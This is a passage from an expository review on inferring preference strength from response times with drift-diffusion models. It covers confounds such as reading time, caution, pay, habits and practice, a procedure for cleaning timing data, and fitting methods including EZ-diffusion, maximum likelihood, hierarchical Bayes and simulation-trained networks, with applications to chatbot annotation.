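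They then tested whether people could do the same. Forty-six observers watched recordings of 12 decisions by each player. The observers always saw the two divisions on offer, and sometimes they also saw how long the player took, what the player chose, or both. When they saw only the divisions, their guesses about the player's ideal division did not correlate significantly with the truth. The correlation was 0.41 when they were also shown times alone and 0.84 when they were also shown choices alone.

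The observers could tell selfish players from generous ones by their decision times, but much less accurately than by their choices, and less accurately than an ideal statistical reasoner could have done from the same times. When observers saw the times as well as the choices, the correlation stayed at 0.84. Seeing the times also didn't significantly improve their predictions of the players' next choices. Twelve choices were probably enough to estimate a preference that varies along a single dimension, so the times could add little.

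### Predicting new choices

Two estimates could be correlated because both contain the same mistake, so predicting choices that were not used to fit the model is a harder test. It is also closer to what most users of these methods want. Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times and a model of the decision process*, compared the drift-diffusion model with the usual logistic model in two experiments. The drift-diffusion model, which used response times, predicted new choices better in both, and it also predicted how long they would take. Without response times, the basic drift-diffusion model gives the same choice probabilities as the logistic model, so the times presumably account for much of the improvement.

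Clithero's model still missed the actual frequency of people's food choices by an average of 21 percentage points, according to *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2023).

Other comparisons support this. *Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions*, a talk on experiments with consumers, reports that the drift-diffusion model predicted choices better than a logit model, and that its advantage was larger for new consumers than for new choices by the same consumers. Echenique and colleagues found that response times carried useful information about preferences in choices between sooner and later payments, as did *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026).

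Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani ran the most direct test of whether times can rank one person's preferences. They used two existing experiments on lotteries. In one, 60 people answered each of 20 questions 48 times. In the other, 30 people answered each of 10 questions 20 times. Their method needs a reference lottery that the person has compared with all the others. If she chooses lottery A over the reference quickly, and lottery B over the reference slowly, she probably likes A much more than the reference and B only a little more. The method therefore predicts that she would choose A over B, although she has never compared them in the data it uses. (What counts as "quickly" also depends on how consistently she made each choice.)

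This method correctly predicted 76% of the new choices in the larger experiment and 72% in the smaller. Standard methods, which estimate a person's attitude to risk from her choices, correctly predicted 55–60% in the larger experiment and 51–59% in the smaller. Accuracy for individuals in the smaller experiment ranged from 33% to 100%. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer had earlier tested the method on snack choices and found that it predicted 81% correctly.

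Some of the improvement may come from dropping formulas that fitted badly, rather than from using response times. The standard methods assumed particular formulas for how people value money, and the new method did not. A fairer comparison would be with a method that also drops these formulas but uses only choices, ranking the lotteries by how often people chose each one over the reference. *Time Will Tell* (2018), which introduced the response-time method, explains that this ranking is correct if the noise has the same distribution in every comparison.

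The advantage also disappeared when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani predicted how often people would choose each lottery, rather than which they would usually choose. Predicting these frequencies required a stronger assumption about noise. The average error was 21 percentage points in the larger experiment, against 14 for the best standard method, and 26 in the smaller one, against 19. But the best standard method differed between the experiments, and a researcher would not have known in advance which to use.

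How much response times can add depends on how many choices a researcher already has. According to *Time Will Tell*, they add nothing to a logit model, or to the similar probit model, when the researcher has many choices and is willing to assume the model's form is correct. With few choices, response times can help even these models. This is consistent with the results from the dictator game, where observers gained nothing from response times once they had seen a dozen choices.

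Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, where people answer dozens or hundreds of similar questions in a row. In a 2024 paper, Khai Chiong, Matthew Shum, Ryan Webb and Richard Chen instead used field data, combining choices and response times in a drift-diffusion model of mobile advertisements. Such data seldom include a separate measure of how much each user wanted the product, so they are better suited to testing whether a model predicts behaviour than whether speed follows preference strength.

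### What a single response time reveals

Konovalov and Krajbich came closest to testing whether a single response time reveals how strong a preference is. In one of their experiments, all 61 people first decided whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Among the 44 who refused, those who decided faster tended to be more loss-averse, as estimated from all 30 of their choices in the experiment (rank correlation 0.43). Among the 17 who accepted, faster decisions went with lower loss aversion. The correlation was similar (0.41), but the group was so small that it could easily be due to chance.

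A correlation of 0.43 is impressive for one answer from each person, but it leaves a lot of error. If both quantities roughly follow a bell curve, guessing that the faster of two refusers is more loss-averse would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The drift-diffusion model itself implies that single decision times are noisy, so more precise timing would not solve this. Suppose a person with a barrier of 1 answers two questions, and her preference is twice as strong in one (v = 2) as in the other (v = 1). If she answers each once, she will be faster on the question with the weaker preference about 34% of the time, even if the model is exactly right and the researcher measures her times perfectly. If she answers each 30 times, her average time will be shorter for the stronger preference about 99% of the time.

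Slow answers are more informative than fast ones. With the same barrier, an indifferent person takes longer than one second in 37% of her decisions, while a person with a strong preference (v = 3) does so in fewer than 1%. A decision that takes more than a second is therefore strong evidence against a strong preference. A decision made within a quarter of a second is weaker evidence for a strong preference, because it happens 40% of the time when v = 3 but also 9% of the time when the person is indifferent. Konovalov and Krajbich focus on the slowest tenth of answers for this reason. In practice, some answers are slow because the person was distracted, which makes slow answers less informative than the model implies.

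Response times can also help identify choices that a person might not repeat. In two of the experiments, people answered the same questions twice. When they chose between money now and money later, the decisions they later reversed had taken a median of 1.36 seconds the first time, compared with 1.17 seconds for those they repeated. For gambles, the medians were 2.36 and 1.40 seconds. The reversed decisions had taken longer even when compared with repeated decisions whose options seemed equally far apart in value. The basic drift-diffusion model does not predict this last result, but a variable drift or a falling barrier would explain it.

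But the shift in probability is modest, and most slow choices still match the person's estimated preferences. Konovalov and Krajbich divided each person's answers into a slower and a faster half, and checked how many in each half agreed with the preferences estimated from all of that person's choices. In the gambling experiment, 80% of the slower answers agreed, compared with 89% of the faster ones. In the other experiments, the gap was between six and eight percentage points.

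Inferring preference strength from one response time also faces what White and Kitchen (2022) call the reverse-inference problem, since a slow answer need not come from a close preference. A person who takes five seconds to refuse a bet may be nearly indifferent, or she may have worked out the odds and be quite sure. Konovalov and Krajbich warn that two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same slow answer, one that the person was well informed and the other that she had no idea which option was better.

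## What else makes an answer fast or slow, and how to correct for it

Researchers who study generosity ran into the reverse-inference problem when they treated fast choices as intuitive and slow ones as deliberate. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak found that people who decided faster gave more money to their group, and suggested that people cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they deliberate. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* (Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, 2017) lists four studies in which selfish choices were faster and three in which fair choices were faster. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) showed that differences in preference strength could produce both results.

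### Why a fast choice need not be intuitive

Suppose a researcher asks people to choose between fresh apples and bruised pears. Most people strongly prefer the apple and choose it quickly. The few who choose the pear prefer it only slightly, so they choose slowly. The researcher might conclude that people like apples by instinct and pears on reflection, but a colleague who offered bruised apples and fresh pears would conclude the opposite.

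Krajbich and colleagues found this pattern in data from 25 people, who each made 70 choices between a division of money that favoured themselves and one that was kinder to a stranger. Selfish choices typically took 2.82 seconds and generous ones 3.10. But people chose selfishly 64% of the time, because the selfish division was clearly attractive in more of the questions. The more often a person chose selfishly, the longer her generous choices took relative to her selfish ones, and people who chose each about equally often showed almost no gap. Neither kind of choice was detectably faster once the analysis controlled for the difference in utility between the two divisions.

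Krajbich and colleagues could also create a difference in response times by selecting questions. In another experiment, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger amount later. Over all 216 questions, immediate and delayed choices took about equally long. When the researchers kept only 140 questions that made the immediate money look attractive, immediate choices were a tenth of a second faster than delayed ones.

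Krajbich and colleagues then repeated the 2012 experiment with 175 students. Each student had 40 points to keep or put into a pool, and every point in the pool gave each of the four group members a fixed amount, originally 0.5 points. They added one version in which students lost more for each point they contributed and one in which they lost less.

| Paid to each person per point given | Average share given | Share given by the faster half | Share given by the slower half |
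|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Faster people gave less when giving was expensive and more when it was cheap. (The difference in the middle row could easily be due to chance.)

Krajbich and colleagues do not deny that people may lean towards generosity, and their argument does not cover experiments that force people to hurry. In *Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary on this critique, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) define intuitive thinking as whatever a situation triggers automatically, and deliberate thinking as the kind that uses working memory. Neither definition includes speed, so speed is at best a symptom of which kind of thinking a person used.

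The critique supports the link between preference strength and response time, because its argument depends on it. But inferring a strong preference from a fast answer is also a reverse inference. Krajbich and colleagues could show that intuition wasn't needed to explain fast answers because they had estimated preference strength from people's choices and could hold it constant. A researcher who wants to infer preference strength from response times has to hold constant everything else that affects those times.

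### Reading

People have to read the options before they can compare them, so longer or harder texts slow their answers. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* estimated non-decision times of 1.00 second for descriptions of actions and 0.79 seconds for descriptions of character traits, probably because the actions were more complex. This 0.21-second gap is twice the difference in response time that Milosavljevic and colleagues found between the closest and clearest snack choices when people took care.

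The problem is far worse with chatbot answers. Someone who reads four words a second needs 100 seconds to read two 200-word answers. If the next pair is 10% longer, reading it takes ten seconds more, which would hide any plausible difference in decision time.

Longer texts delay every answer, including the fastest, whereas a weaker preference mainly delays the slowest. So if a person's fastest answers are slower for one kind of question than another, reading time is a likely cause. The usual remedy is to compare only questions of similar length, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest grouping comparisons by the complexity of the text. This won't work perfectly, because people often compare while they read. Someone who meets an absurd claim in the first line may stop reading there, and then her short reading time is a sign of a strong preference.

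### Caution, time pressure and pay

In the drift-diffusion model, differences in caution can hide differences in preference strength. One person has a drift of v = 1 and a barrier of a = 1, so her mean decision time is tanh(1)/1 = 0.76. Another has a drift of v = 2 and a barrier of a = 1.5, so her mean is 1.5 × tanh(3)/2 = 0.75. Their mean times are nearly the same, although the second person's preference is twice as strong.

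But the first person picks her preferred option 88% of the time and the second 99.8%. If each answered 20 such questions twice, the first would contradict herself on about four and the second probably on none. The second person's decision times would also vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.43 compared with 0.58.

Older adults have higher barriers and longer non-decision times than younger adults. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, a meta-analysis, found average differences of 0.73 standard deviations for barriers and 1.67 for non-decision times. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the average older adult has a higher barrier than about 77% of younger adults and a longer non-decision time than about 95%. A researcher who ignored these differences would mistake older adults' slower answers for weaker preferences.

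Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, had 141 younger and 157 older adults choose repeatedly between two slot machines. The two groups chose the better machine about equally often (75% and 76% of the time), so accuracy alone would not reveal how they differed. But the older adults were slower, and in the fitted model, higher barriers and longer non-decision times accounted for this. Their estimated drift was also lower, meaning their evidence was weaker relative to the noise, whereas Ratcliff and colleagues report that drift does not fall with age in many laboratory tasks.

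Comparing each person only with herself removes such differences, provided her caution stays constant, but instructions can easily change it. *The diffusion model visualizer* describes experiments in which people raised their barriers when researchers asked them to be accurate or to work especially carefully. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann list less obvious influences, such as an advertisement that gives the expected length of a study, or a rule that nobody may leave until the slowest person has finished. They suggest letting people who finish early do something enjoyable, such as browsing the internet.

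Suppose a person with v = 1 lowers her barrier from 1 to 0.7 halfway through a session because she wants to go home. Her mean decision time falls from 0.76 to 0.42. A researcher who assumed that the barrier had stayed at 1 would conclude that her preferences had become more than twice as strong. Again, the researcher could detect the error from her choices, which become less consistent as they become faster.

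Paying people per item gives them a reason to lower their barriers. With v = 1, a = 1 and 0.6 seconds of reading and clicking per question, a person can answer about 44 questions a minute. If she halves her barrier, she can answer 72 and earn 64% more, but the chance that she picks her preferred option falls from 88% to 73%. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann describe evidence that people doing a repetitive task start out too careful to maximise their earnings, then move towards the speed that pays best. An annotator paid per item may therefore get faster over her first few hundred comparisons for reasons unrelated to the options.

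Lee and Daunizeau (2021), in *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, tested how money affects deliberation by deducting €0.20 per second from a €5 bonus in seven of 74 food choices. Response times and reported effort broadly followed the prediction that people would deliberate less on these choices. Paying by the hour removes the incentive to hurry, although it may encourage dawdling. Researchers should use the same payment scheme throughout a study and avoid comparing times collected under different schemes.

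### Two good options or two poor ones

People choose faster between two excellent options than between two mediocre ones that differ in value by the same amount, as the model with attention-dependent drift predicts. Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025) reanalysed 40 datasets in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*. In 19 of the 21 datasets on personal preferences, people chose significantly faster when the options' combined value was higher, and one dataset showed the reverse. On average, a rise of one standard deviation in combined value shortened response times by about 4.5%, so a pair one standard deviation above average would take about 9% less time than a pair one standard deviation below. The effect was close to zero when people chose between numbers or numerical gambles.

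The effect of combined value can be nearly as large as that of preference strength. In two studies reported in *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know*, the regression coefficient for combined value was about two-thirds to three-quarters as large as the one for the difference in value. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, the coefficient for combined value was slightly larger than the one for the difference.

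Researchers disagree about why people choose faster between valuable options. Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos*, argue that people are better at telling valuable options apart. If so, a fast choice between two good options would partly reflect clearer evidence, and people would also choose the better option more reliably. Pirrone and colleagues found that accuracy fell in brightness tasks and did not change consistently in other tasks. Because the cause is disputed, it is risky to treat the extra speed as a sign of a stronger preference.

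Whether an option counts as good also depends on the question. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates of value-based decision-making* compared choices of the best item in a set with choices of the worst. It concluded that people choose faster when the options suit the goal, rather than when they are rewarding. An annotator asked to mark the worse of two chatbot answers might therefore be quickest when both are bad.

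A reward model may overestimate small differences between two good answers and underestimate differences between two poor ones. A researcher can correct for this by first estimating utilities from choices alone or from ratings, then comparing response times only among pairs with a similar combined value. The correction depends on those first estimates, so it will be rough when choices are scarce.

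### Uncertainty about one's own values

A person may take a long time to choose between an apple and a durian because she has never eaten a durian. Lee and Daunizeau had 41 people rate 148 foods and mark the range of ratings they considered possible for each. People chose more slowly between two foods when they had rated them similarly and when they were less certain of the ratings. Certainty had half as large an effect as the difference in ratings.

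*An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making* (Lee and Coricelli, 2020) later found no detectable effect of certainty on choice times in an online experiment, although people were more confident in choices between foods whose value they were sure of. *Evidence or Confidence* combined these data with data from a related study. When the foods had similar ratings, choices that people felt unsure about took 0.49 seconds longer than choices they felt confident about. However, people reported their confidence after choosing, so a slow decision may have made them less confident.

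When a person answers slowly because she is uncertain about the options, her slowness accurately reflects weak evidence, and she might well answer differently tomorrow. But it doesn't mean she would value the options equally if she knew them better. For example, an annotator who knows no tax law may be slow to choose between two answers about it even when one is far better.

If people change their rating of an item when asked again, that is a sign of uncertainty. Lee and Coricelli asked another group to rate each snack three times, and the ratings people felt less sure of varied more. A researcher can therefore ask for a second rating of some items, or ask on a separate screen how sure people are, and use the answers to interpret the response times.

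### Habits and default answers

Someone who usually prefers jazz to rock may start each choice leaning towards the jazz album. Lopez-Persem, Domenech and Pessiglione (2016), in *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain*, studied this bias in 24 people, who chose between items from two categories of music, food or magazines. When people had rated the two items equally, they still chose the one from their preferred category about 66% of the time. They were also 357 milliseconds faster when they chose from that category, regardless of how far apart the ratings were. A second group of 23 people showed almost the same effects.

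A shifted starting point explained these results better than a change in drift. Suppose a person is indifferent between a jazz album and a rock album (v = 0), with a barrier of 1, but starts at +0.3 towards jazz. The model predicts that she will choose jazz 65% of the time, after 0.77 seconds on average, and rock 35% of the time, after 1.17 seconds. If she chose jazz quickly, a researcher might infer a clear preference that does not exist.

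The lean towards a default should fade in slower answers, because later evidence gradually outweighs it, and Lopez-Persem and colleagues found that it did. *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know* reports that people similarly favoured the item they saw first, but less so when they took longer to answer.

Krajbich and colleagues, by contrast, found no speed advantage for either kind of answer once they accounted for preference strength. The results may differ because Lopez-Persem and colleagues announced the two categories before each block of nine choices, which gave people time to form a default. Annotators who compare the same two chatbots throughout a batch could also form a default if they can recognise the chatbots.

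Past choices can also speed up later ones. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, people were faster to choose options they had often chosen during training, and this effect was almost as large as the effect of value. When they chose the option they had picked less often in the past, its value made almost no difference to their speed. So an annotator who habitually picks the longer answer may be slow whenever she picks the shorter one, even if it is much better.

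Placing each option on the left or right at random keeps a habit of clicking on one side from always favouring the same option. It does not correct for a habit of choosing longer answers or a familiar brand. To correct for those habits, a researcher needs either to use a model with an adjustable starting point or to compare response times separately for answers that follow the habit and answers that go against it.

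### Practice, fatigue, guesses and interruptions

Practice speeds up both ratings and choices. When Lee and Coricelli had students rate 200 snacks three times, the average rating took 4.75 seconds in the first round, 3.77 in the second and 3.58 in the third. In *Dissociable roles of cortical excitation-inhibition balance during patch-leaving versus value-guided decisions*, later choices were faster, and a question's position affected response time about as much as the difference in value did. This may be partly because people become less cautious. *Integrating computational modeling, neuroimaging, and neuromodulation to decompose perceptual decision-making in healthy aging* describes a study in which practice brought older people's barriers close to those of younger people.

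The effect of fatigue is harder to predict, because a tired person may slow down as her mind wanders or speed up to finish. Practice questions at the start, a random question order and an adjustment for each question's position all help correct for changes in speed during the study. If everyone answered the questions in the same order, the first ones would seem to involve the closest preferences, because people answer more slowly before they have had practice.

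Guesses are particularly misleading because they are fast but unrelated to what the person wants. With either a constant or a falling barrier, a person's fastest answers should be at least as reliable as her others. If they are hardly better than chance, she was probably guessing on some of them, although a strong default can also produce fast errors.

Interruptions lengthen response times, sometimes by minutes, and even one can distort an average. If nine answers take two seconds each and a phone call stretches the tenth to two minutes, the mean is 13.8 seconds. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann suggest using medians or taking logarithms to limit the influence of extreme times. They also cite a warning that medians from small samples are biased, so researchers should not use them to compare conditions with different numbers of answers.

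### A procedure for recording and cleaning response times

Some of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct, so the procedure begins before anyone answers a question. Each step can also remove some information a researcher wants to keep.

1. Start the clock when both options are fully visible, and stop it when the person makes her choice. In the pool experiment, Krajbich and colleagues stopped the clock when people clicked "OK", so their times included typing a number. Small errors in the clock matter less if they are constant. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann cite a test in which light sensors gave times half a second shorter than a popular program for economics experiments, without changing the conclusions. With long texts, a researcher could let people read first and start the clock when the question appears. But people with strong preferences may already have decided by then, and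 this method would miss the difference between them and people who decided quickly afterwards. If participants know about the clock, the instructions should make clear that speed earns nothing, because even imagined time pressure can change behaviour.

2. Ask for one judgement on each timed screen. Lee and Daunizeau timed the choice by itself, then asked about confidence and effort on later screens. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that extra questions about quality and reasons obscured any link between time and preference strength in one dataset of chatbot comparisons. The cost is that people may read less carefully if they do not have to justify their answers.

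3. Log when the browser window loses focus. This identifies some interruptions that would otherwise look like hard decisions. But an annotator may leave the window to check a medical claim, and discarding her answer would remove some of the most careful judgements. It is safer to keep the choice and ignore only its time. The log also misses anyone who looks at her phone while the window stays open.

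4. Randomise the sides and the order of questions. Wagner, Mathar and Peters (2022), in *Gambling Environment Exposure Increases Temporal Discounting but Improves Model-Based Control*, randomly switched the sides of the immediate and delayed payments. Randomising does not remove a habit from any single answer, but it stops the habit from consistently favouring one option. It can also add a little time, because people can no longer rely on finding the same kind of option in the same place.

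5. Repeat some questions, far apart. The repeats show how consistent a person's choices are, which helps to distinguish caution from weak preference, and how much she has sped up with practice. If she remembers her first answer, she will seem more consistent and decisive than she is. A researcher should not discard questions on which people changed their minds, because many of them involve close preferences.

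6. Set limits for very fast and very slow answers before looking at the results. For choices between snacks, Lee and Pezzulo excluded times under 0.5 seconds, which they considered too short to recognise and compare the foods, and over 10 seconds, which suggested lost attention. This removed 2.8% of answers. Wagner and colleagues instead excluded each person's fastest and slowest 2.5%, which adapts to her pace but always removes 5% of her answers, even if all of them are sound. Fixed limits need to suit the task, since 10 seconds would exclude almost every comparison of long texts.

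Lee and Coricelli excluded times more than three median absolute deviations above a person's median. (The median absolute deviation is the typical distance between a person's times and their median.) This removed about five of each person's 100 choices. But decision times have a long tail, so the rule can remove answers that were slow because the person was hesitating. Suppose a person with a barrier of 1 is indifferent on half her questions and has a strong preference (v = 3) on the rest. In the drift-diffusion model, the rule would discard about a third of her indifferent answers and fewer than 1% of the others, even if nobody interrupted her. A generous upper limit is therefore better, perhaps with a method that gives extreme times less weight instead of removing them.

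7. Adjust for length. A researcher can estimate how many seconds each extra word adds, then subtract that amount from the response time. This should come before taking logarithms, because reading adds time to a decision rather than multiplying it. The adjustment should use the combined length of the two texts. Using the difference in length could remove real preferences, since people may strongly prefer a full answer to a one-line reply. Even combined length may be related to preference strength, if longer texts contain more mistakes or more reasons to prefer one of them.

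8. Compare each person's times only with her own. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* notes that differences between people matter more when answers take longer, and many of its answers took 15 to 35 seconds. Ranking the times within each person removes her usual pace, and limiting the comparison to one session also removes some changes in caution. But it erases real differences in how much people care. If one person's preferences have drifts of 0.5 and 1 and another's have drifts of 2 and 3, both people simply have one weaker and one stronger preference. It can also mislead when people answer different questions, because the slowest answer from someone who saw only easy questions may show a stronger preference than the fastest from someone who saw only hard ones.

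## Fitting and testing the model on one person's answers

After recording and cleaning a person's response times, a researcher estimates that person's drift, barrier and non-decision time. The simplest method can be done with a calculator but requires many answers to the same question. Other methods make better use of scarce data, though they require more computation or more assumptions.

### EZ-diffusion

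In 2007 Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Han van der Maas and Raoul Grasman published EZ-diffusion, which calculates the three parameters from the mean response time M, the variance of the response times V, and the accuracy P. When there is no correct answer, P can be the share of answers that match the person's more frequent choice. The method assumes the basic model, in which the parameters never vary and the total starts midway between the barriers.

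The calculation begins with the log-odds, L = ln(P / (1 − P)). Then

v = [L × (P²L − PL + P − ½) / V]^(1/4)

a = L / (2v)

non-decision time = M − a(2P − 1) / v.

The formula for v comes from the model's formula for the variance of decision times. A constant non-decision time adds nothing to the variance, so the researcher can find the drift without knowing how long the person spent reading and clicking. The formula for a rearranges the model's choice formula. The last line subtracts the mean decision time from the mean response time.

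The inventors' own example has four imaginary people. The last three columns give the results on the scale used here.

| Person | Accuracy | Mean time | Variance | Drift | Barrier | Non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George | 95.3% | 0.517 s | 0.024 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 s |
| Rich | 95.3% | 0.467 s | 0.024 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.25 s |
| Amy | 88.1% | 0.422 s | 0.009 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 s |
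| Mark | 88.1% | 0.372 s | 0.009 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 s |

For Amy, L is 2.00 and the expression in square brackets is 38.1, so her drift is 2.48 and her barrier is 0.40. Her mean decision time is then 0.12 seconds, which leaves 0.30 seconds for everything else. George takes 39% longer than Mark and is more accurate, but all four people have the same drift, so if they were choosing between snacks, their preferences would be equally strong.

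The original paper sets the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1 instead of 1, and its a is the whole distance between the barriers. It therefore lists Amy's drift as 0.25 and her barrier separation as 0.08. Multiplying the drift by 10 and the separation by 5 converts them to the scale used here.

Mistakes with units are easy to make. *The EZ-Diffusion Model*, an online calculator for the method, warns that converting a variance from milliseconds to seconds means dividing by a million. Dividing by a thousand instead would make the drift 5.6 times too small.

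A single distraction can also distort the estimate a lot, because it inflates the variance of the response times. If one of Amy's 100 answers took three seconds, her estimated drift would fall from 2.5 to 1.5.

The formulas break down when a person always gives the same answer, because L is then infinite. A common fix is to count half an error, so that 30 As out of 30 become an accuracy of 98.3%. The two people described earlier, with barriers of 1 and drifts of 2.3 and 4.6, would both probably answer A all 30 times. Even if the researcher knew the variance of their response times exactly, the corrected formulas would give drifts of 2.2 and 3.6. The ranking would be correct, but part of the second person's speed would be attributed to a low barrier (0.57 instead of 1).

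The method's developers tested it on simulated people who gave 50, 250 or 1,000 answers. The estimates were almost unbiased in every case. They varied considerably between simulated datasets of 50 answers, but little between those of 250.

Those simulated people had the same drift on every question, and the method does much worse when drifts differ. Suppose a person with a barrier of 1 has a drift of 1 on half her questions and 3 on the other half. If a researcher pools all her answers, EZ-diffusion gives a drift of about 1.35, well below the average of 2, because it treats the differences between questions as noise. It also underestimates her non-decision time by more than a tenth of a second.

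A bias towards one option also causes errors, but it is easy to detect. In simulations in *An Overcomplete Approach to Fitting Drift-Diffusion Decision Models to Trial-By-Trial Data* (Feltgen and Daunizeau, 2021), the starting point was the only parameter that made one answer faster and the other slower. If a person is clearly quicker when she chooses the left-hand option, whichever snack is there, EZ-diffusion is the wrong method.

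### Maximum likelihood

Summary statistics discard much of the information in the response times. Maximum likelihood instead uses each answer and its time, and looks for the parameters that make the whole set of answers most probable. This requires the first-passage density, which gives the probability, per unit of time, that the total first reaches a particular barrier at a particular moment. For choice c after decision time t, it is

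f(t, c) = e^(cav − v²t/2) × g(t),

where g(t) is the density for a person with no drift:

g(t) = (π / 4a²) × [e^(−π²t/8a²) − 3e^(−9π²t/8a²) + 5e^(−25π²t/8a²) − …].

The series is infinite, but its later terms soon become negligible unless t is very small. The drift appears only in the first factor, so its effect is easy to see. If a = 1 and a person chooses A after half a second, that answer is e^(2 − 1) ≈ 2.7 times as probable with a drift of 2 as with no drift. If she chooses A after two seconds, that answer is about one-seventh as probable with a drift of 2 as with no drift.

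If the researcher already knows the barrier, a, and the non-decision time, the best estimate of the drift for one question is a × (number of As − number of Bs) / total decision time. For example, nine As and one B in a total of eight seconds, with a = 1, give a drift of 1. Usually all three parameters are unknown, and a computer has to search for the best combination. Vandekerckhove and Tuerlinckx (2007), in *Fitting the Ratcliff diffusion model to experimental data*, note that this takes some skill in numerical optimisation. Ready-made programs now automate much of the fitting, and Ohio State University's *The Diffusion Decision Model for Non-Specialists* lists several, including fast-dm, DMAT and HDDM.

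This method is especially sensitive to fast guesses. No answer can take less than the non-decision time, so the estimate of that time can't exceed the fastest response time. If a person needs 0.6 seconds to read and click but once clicks by accident after 0.2 seconds, the estimate must fall below 0.2 seconds, and all her other decisions seem at least 0.4 seconds longer than they were. A researcher can protect against this by assuming that a small share of answers are random and estimating that share too.

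Maximum likelihood can handle a different drift for every question if a formula links the drifts, for example by making each one a multiple of the difference between two ratings. It becomes slow for versions of the model without a simple density, such as those with falling barriers. Feltgen and Daunizeau avoid using the density. The total must equal the barrier at the moment of decision, so they write this as an equation for each answer and treat the noise in that answer as an unknown. This creates more unknowns than data, so they must also assume how large the noise is likely to be. In their simulations, the method matched existing ones for simple versions of the model and outperformed them for complex ones.

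The full model of Ratcliff and his colleagues, in which drift, starting point and non-decision time all vary from answer to answer, has seven parameters and needs far more data. As a rule of thumb, estimating the distribution of response times for errors takes about ten errors, which means 200 answers per condition if a person errs 5% of the time. Classic experiments collected many more. *Time-varying boundaries for diffusion models of decision making and response time* reports that each of the three people in a 1998 experiment by Ratcliff and Rouder made about 8,000 judgements over 11 days. Few people would choose between the same snacks that many times, and few would still care about their choices by the end.

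### Using other people's answers

When each person has given only a few answers, a researcher can use other people's answers to improve the estimates for each person. Hierarchical Bayesian fitting assumes that people's drifts, barriers and non-decision times each follow a distribution across the group. It estimates the group distributions and the individual values together, and pulls each person's estimates towards the group average, more strongly when that person's data are noisier.

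Suppose drifts in a group average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one woman's drift, estimated from her answers alone, is 3. If that estimate has a standard error of 1, the method moves it most of the way to the group average, to 1.8. If she has given many more answers and the standard error is 0.25, the method moves it only to 2.7.

This usually reduces the average error across the group, but it pulls the estimates for people with unusual preferences too far toward the group average. The woman in the example may well have a drift of 3, but with few answers her estimate will be much more typical of the group. Hierarchical fitting therefore suits studies of groups better than studies of unusual individuals.

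Researchers usually carry out the calculation with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which proposes one set of parameters after another and accepts or rejects each according to how well it fits the data. The accepted sets show which values are plausible and how uncertain the estimates are. The procedure is reliable but slow, and it must be run again for every dataset. *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* (2025) reduces the computation by combining hierarchical fitting with EZ-diffusion.

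### Neural networks trained on simulations

Simulating answers from a drift-diffusion model is much easier than inferring its parameters from answers. A researcher can therefore simulate answers for millions of randomly chosen sets of parameters, then train a neural network to recover the parameters from the answers. Training may take hours or days, but the trained network can estimate a person's parameters, and the uncertainty in those estimates, almost instantly. This speed makes it possible to analyse very large datasets, or to choose each question based on a person's previous answers.

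The main drawback is that a network learns the layout of the experiment along with the model. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Divide-and-conquer* that a network trained on three conditions, such as three levels of difficulty, cannot analyse four. They instead train one network on pairs of conditions. They then split a larger experiment into pairs, use each answer only once, and combine the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In tests with 100, 200 and 500 simulated answers per condition, this method was about as accurate as Markov chain Monte Carlo and cut the computation by several orders of magnitude. Combining the estimates this way works best when the uncertainty in each follows a bell curve, which is a reasonable assumption with hundreds of answers but a doubtful one with a dozen.

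In *CogFormer*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained a single network on many versions of several models. Their later paper, *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026), describes a second version of the network that covers 14.6 billion combinations of models, parameters and experimental variables. Training it took about a day on one graphics processor and used 192 million simulated datasets.

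This flexibility reduces accuracy only slightly. For the drift-diffusion model, the network's normalised error was 0.054, compared with 0.046 for networks trained on one version each. The network still benefits from more data. Raising the number of answers from 200 to 1,000 reduced the average error by 31–40%. The network was less accurate on models it had not originally learned. After extra training on the linear ballistic accumulator, its error was 0.134, compared with 0.076 for dedicated networks.

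### When the drift changes with gaze

In the model with attention-dependent drift, a person's eyes follow a different path in every decision, so each answer needs its own calculation, which takes a lot of computing time. As a shortcut, many researchers average the drift over the whole decision, weighted by how long the person looked at each option, and put that average into the formula for a constant drift.

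*Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models* (Liu, Fengler and colleagues, 2025) proves that this shortcut can give the wrong answer however much data there is. The simplest example has one barrier at a height of 1 and a drift that is constant for the first half-second, then drops to zero. When the true initial drift was 1, the shortcut gave an estimate of 2.61 from 10,000 simulated decisions, while proper maximum likelihood gave 0.996.

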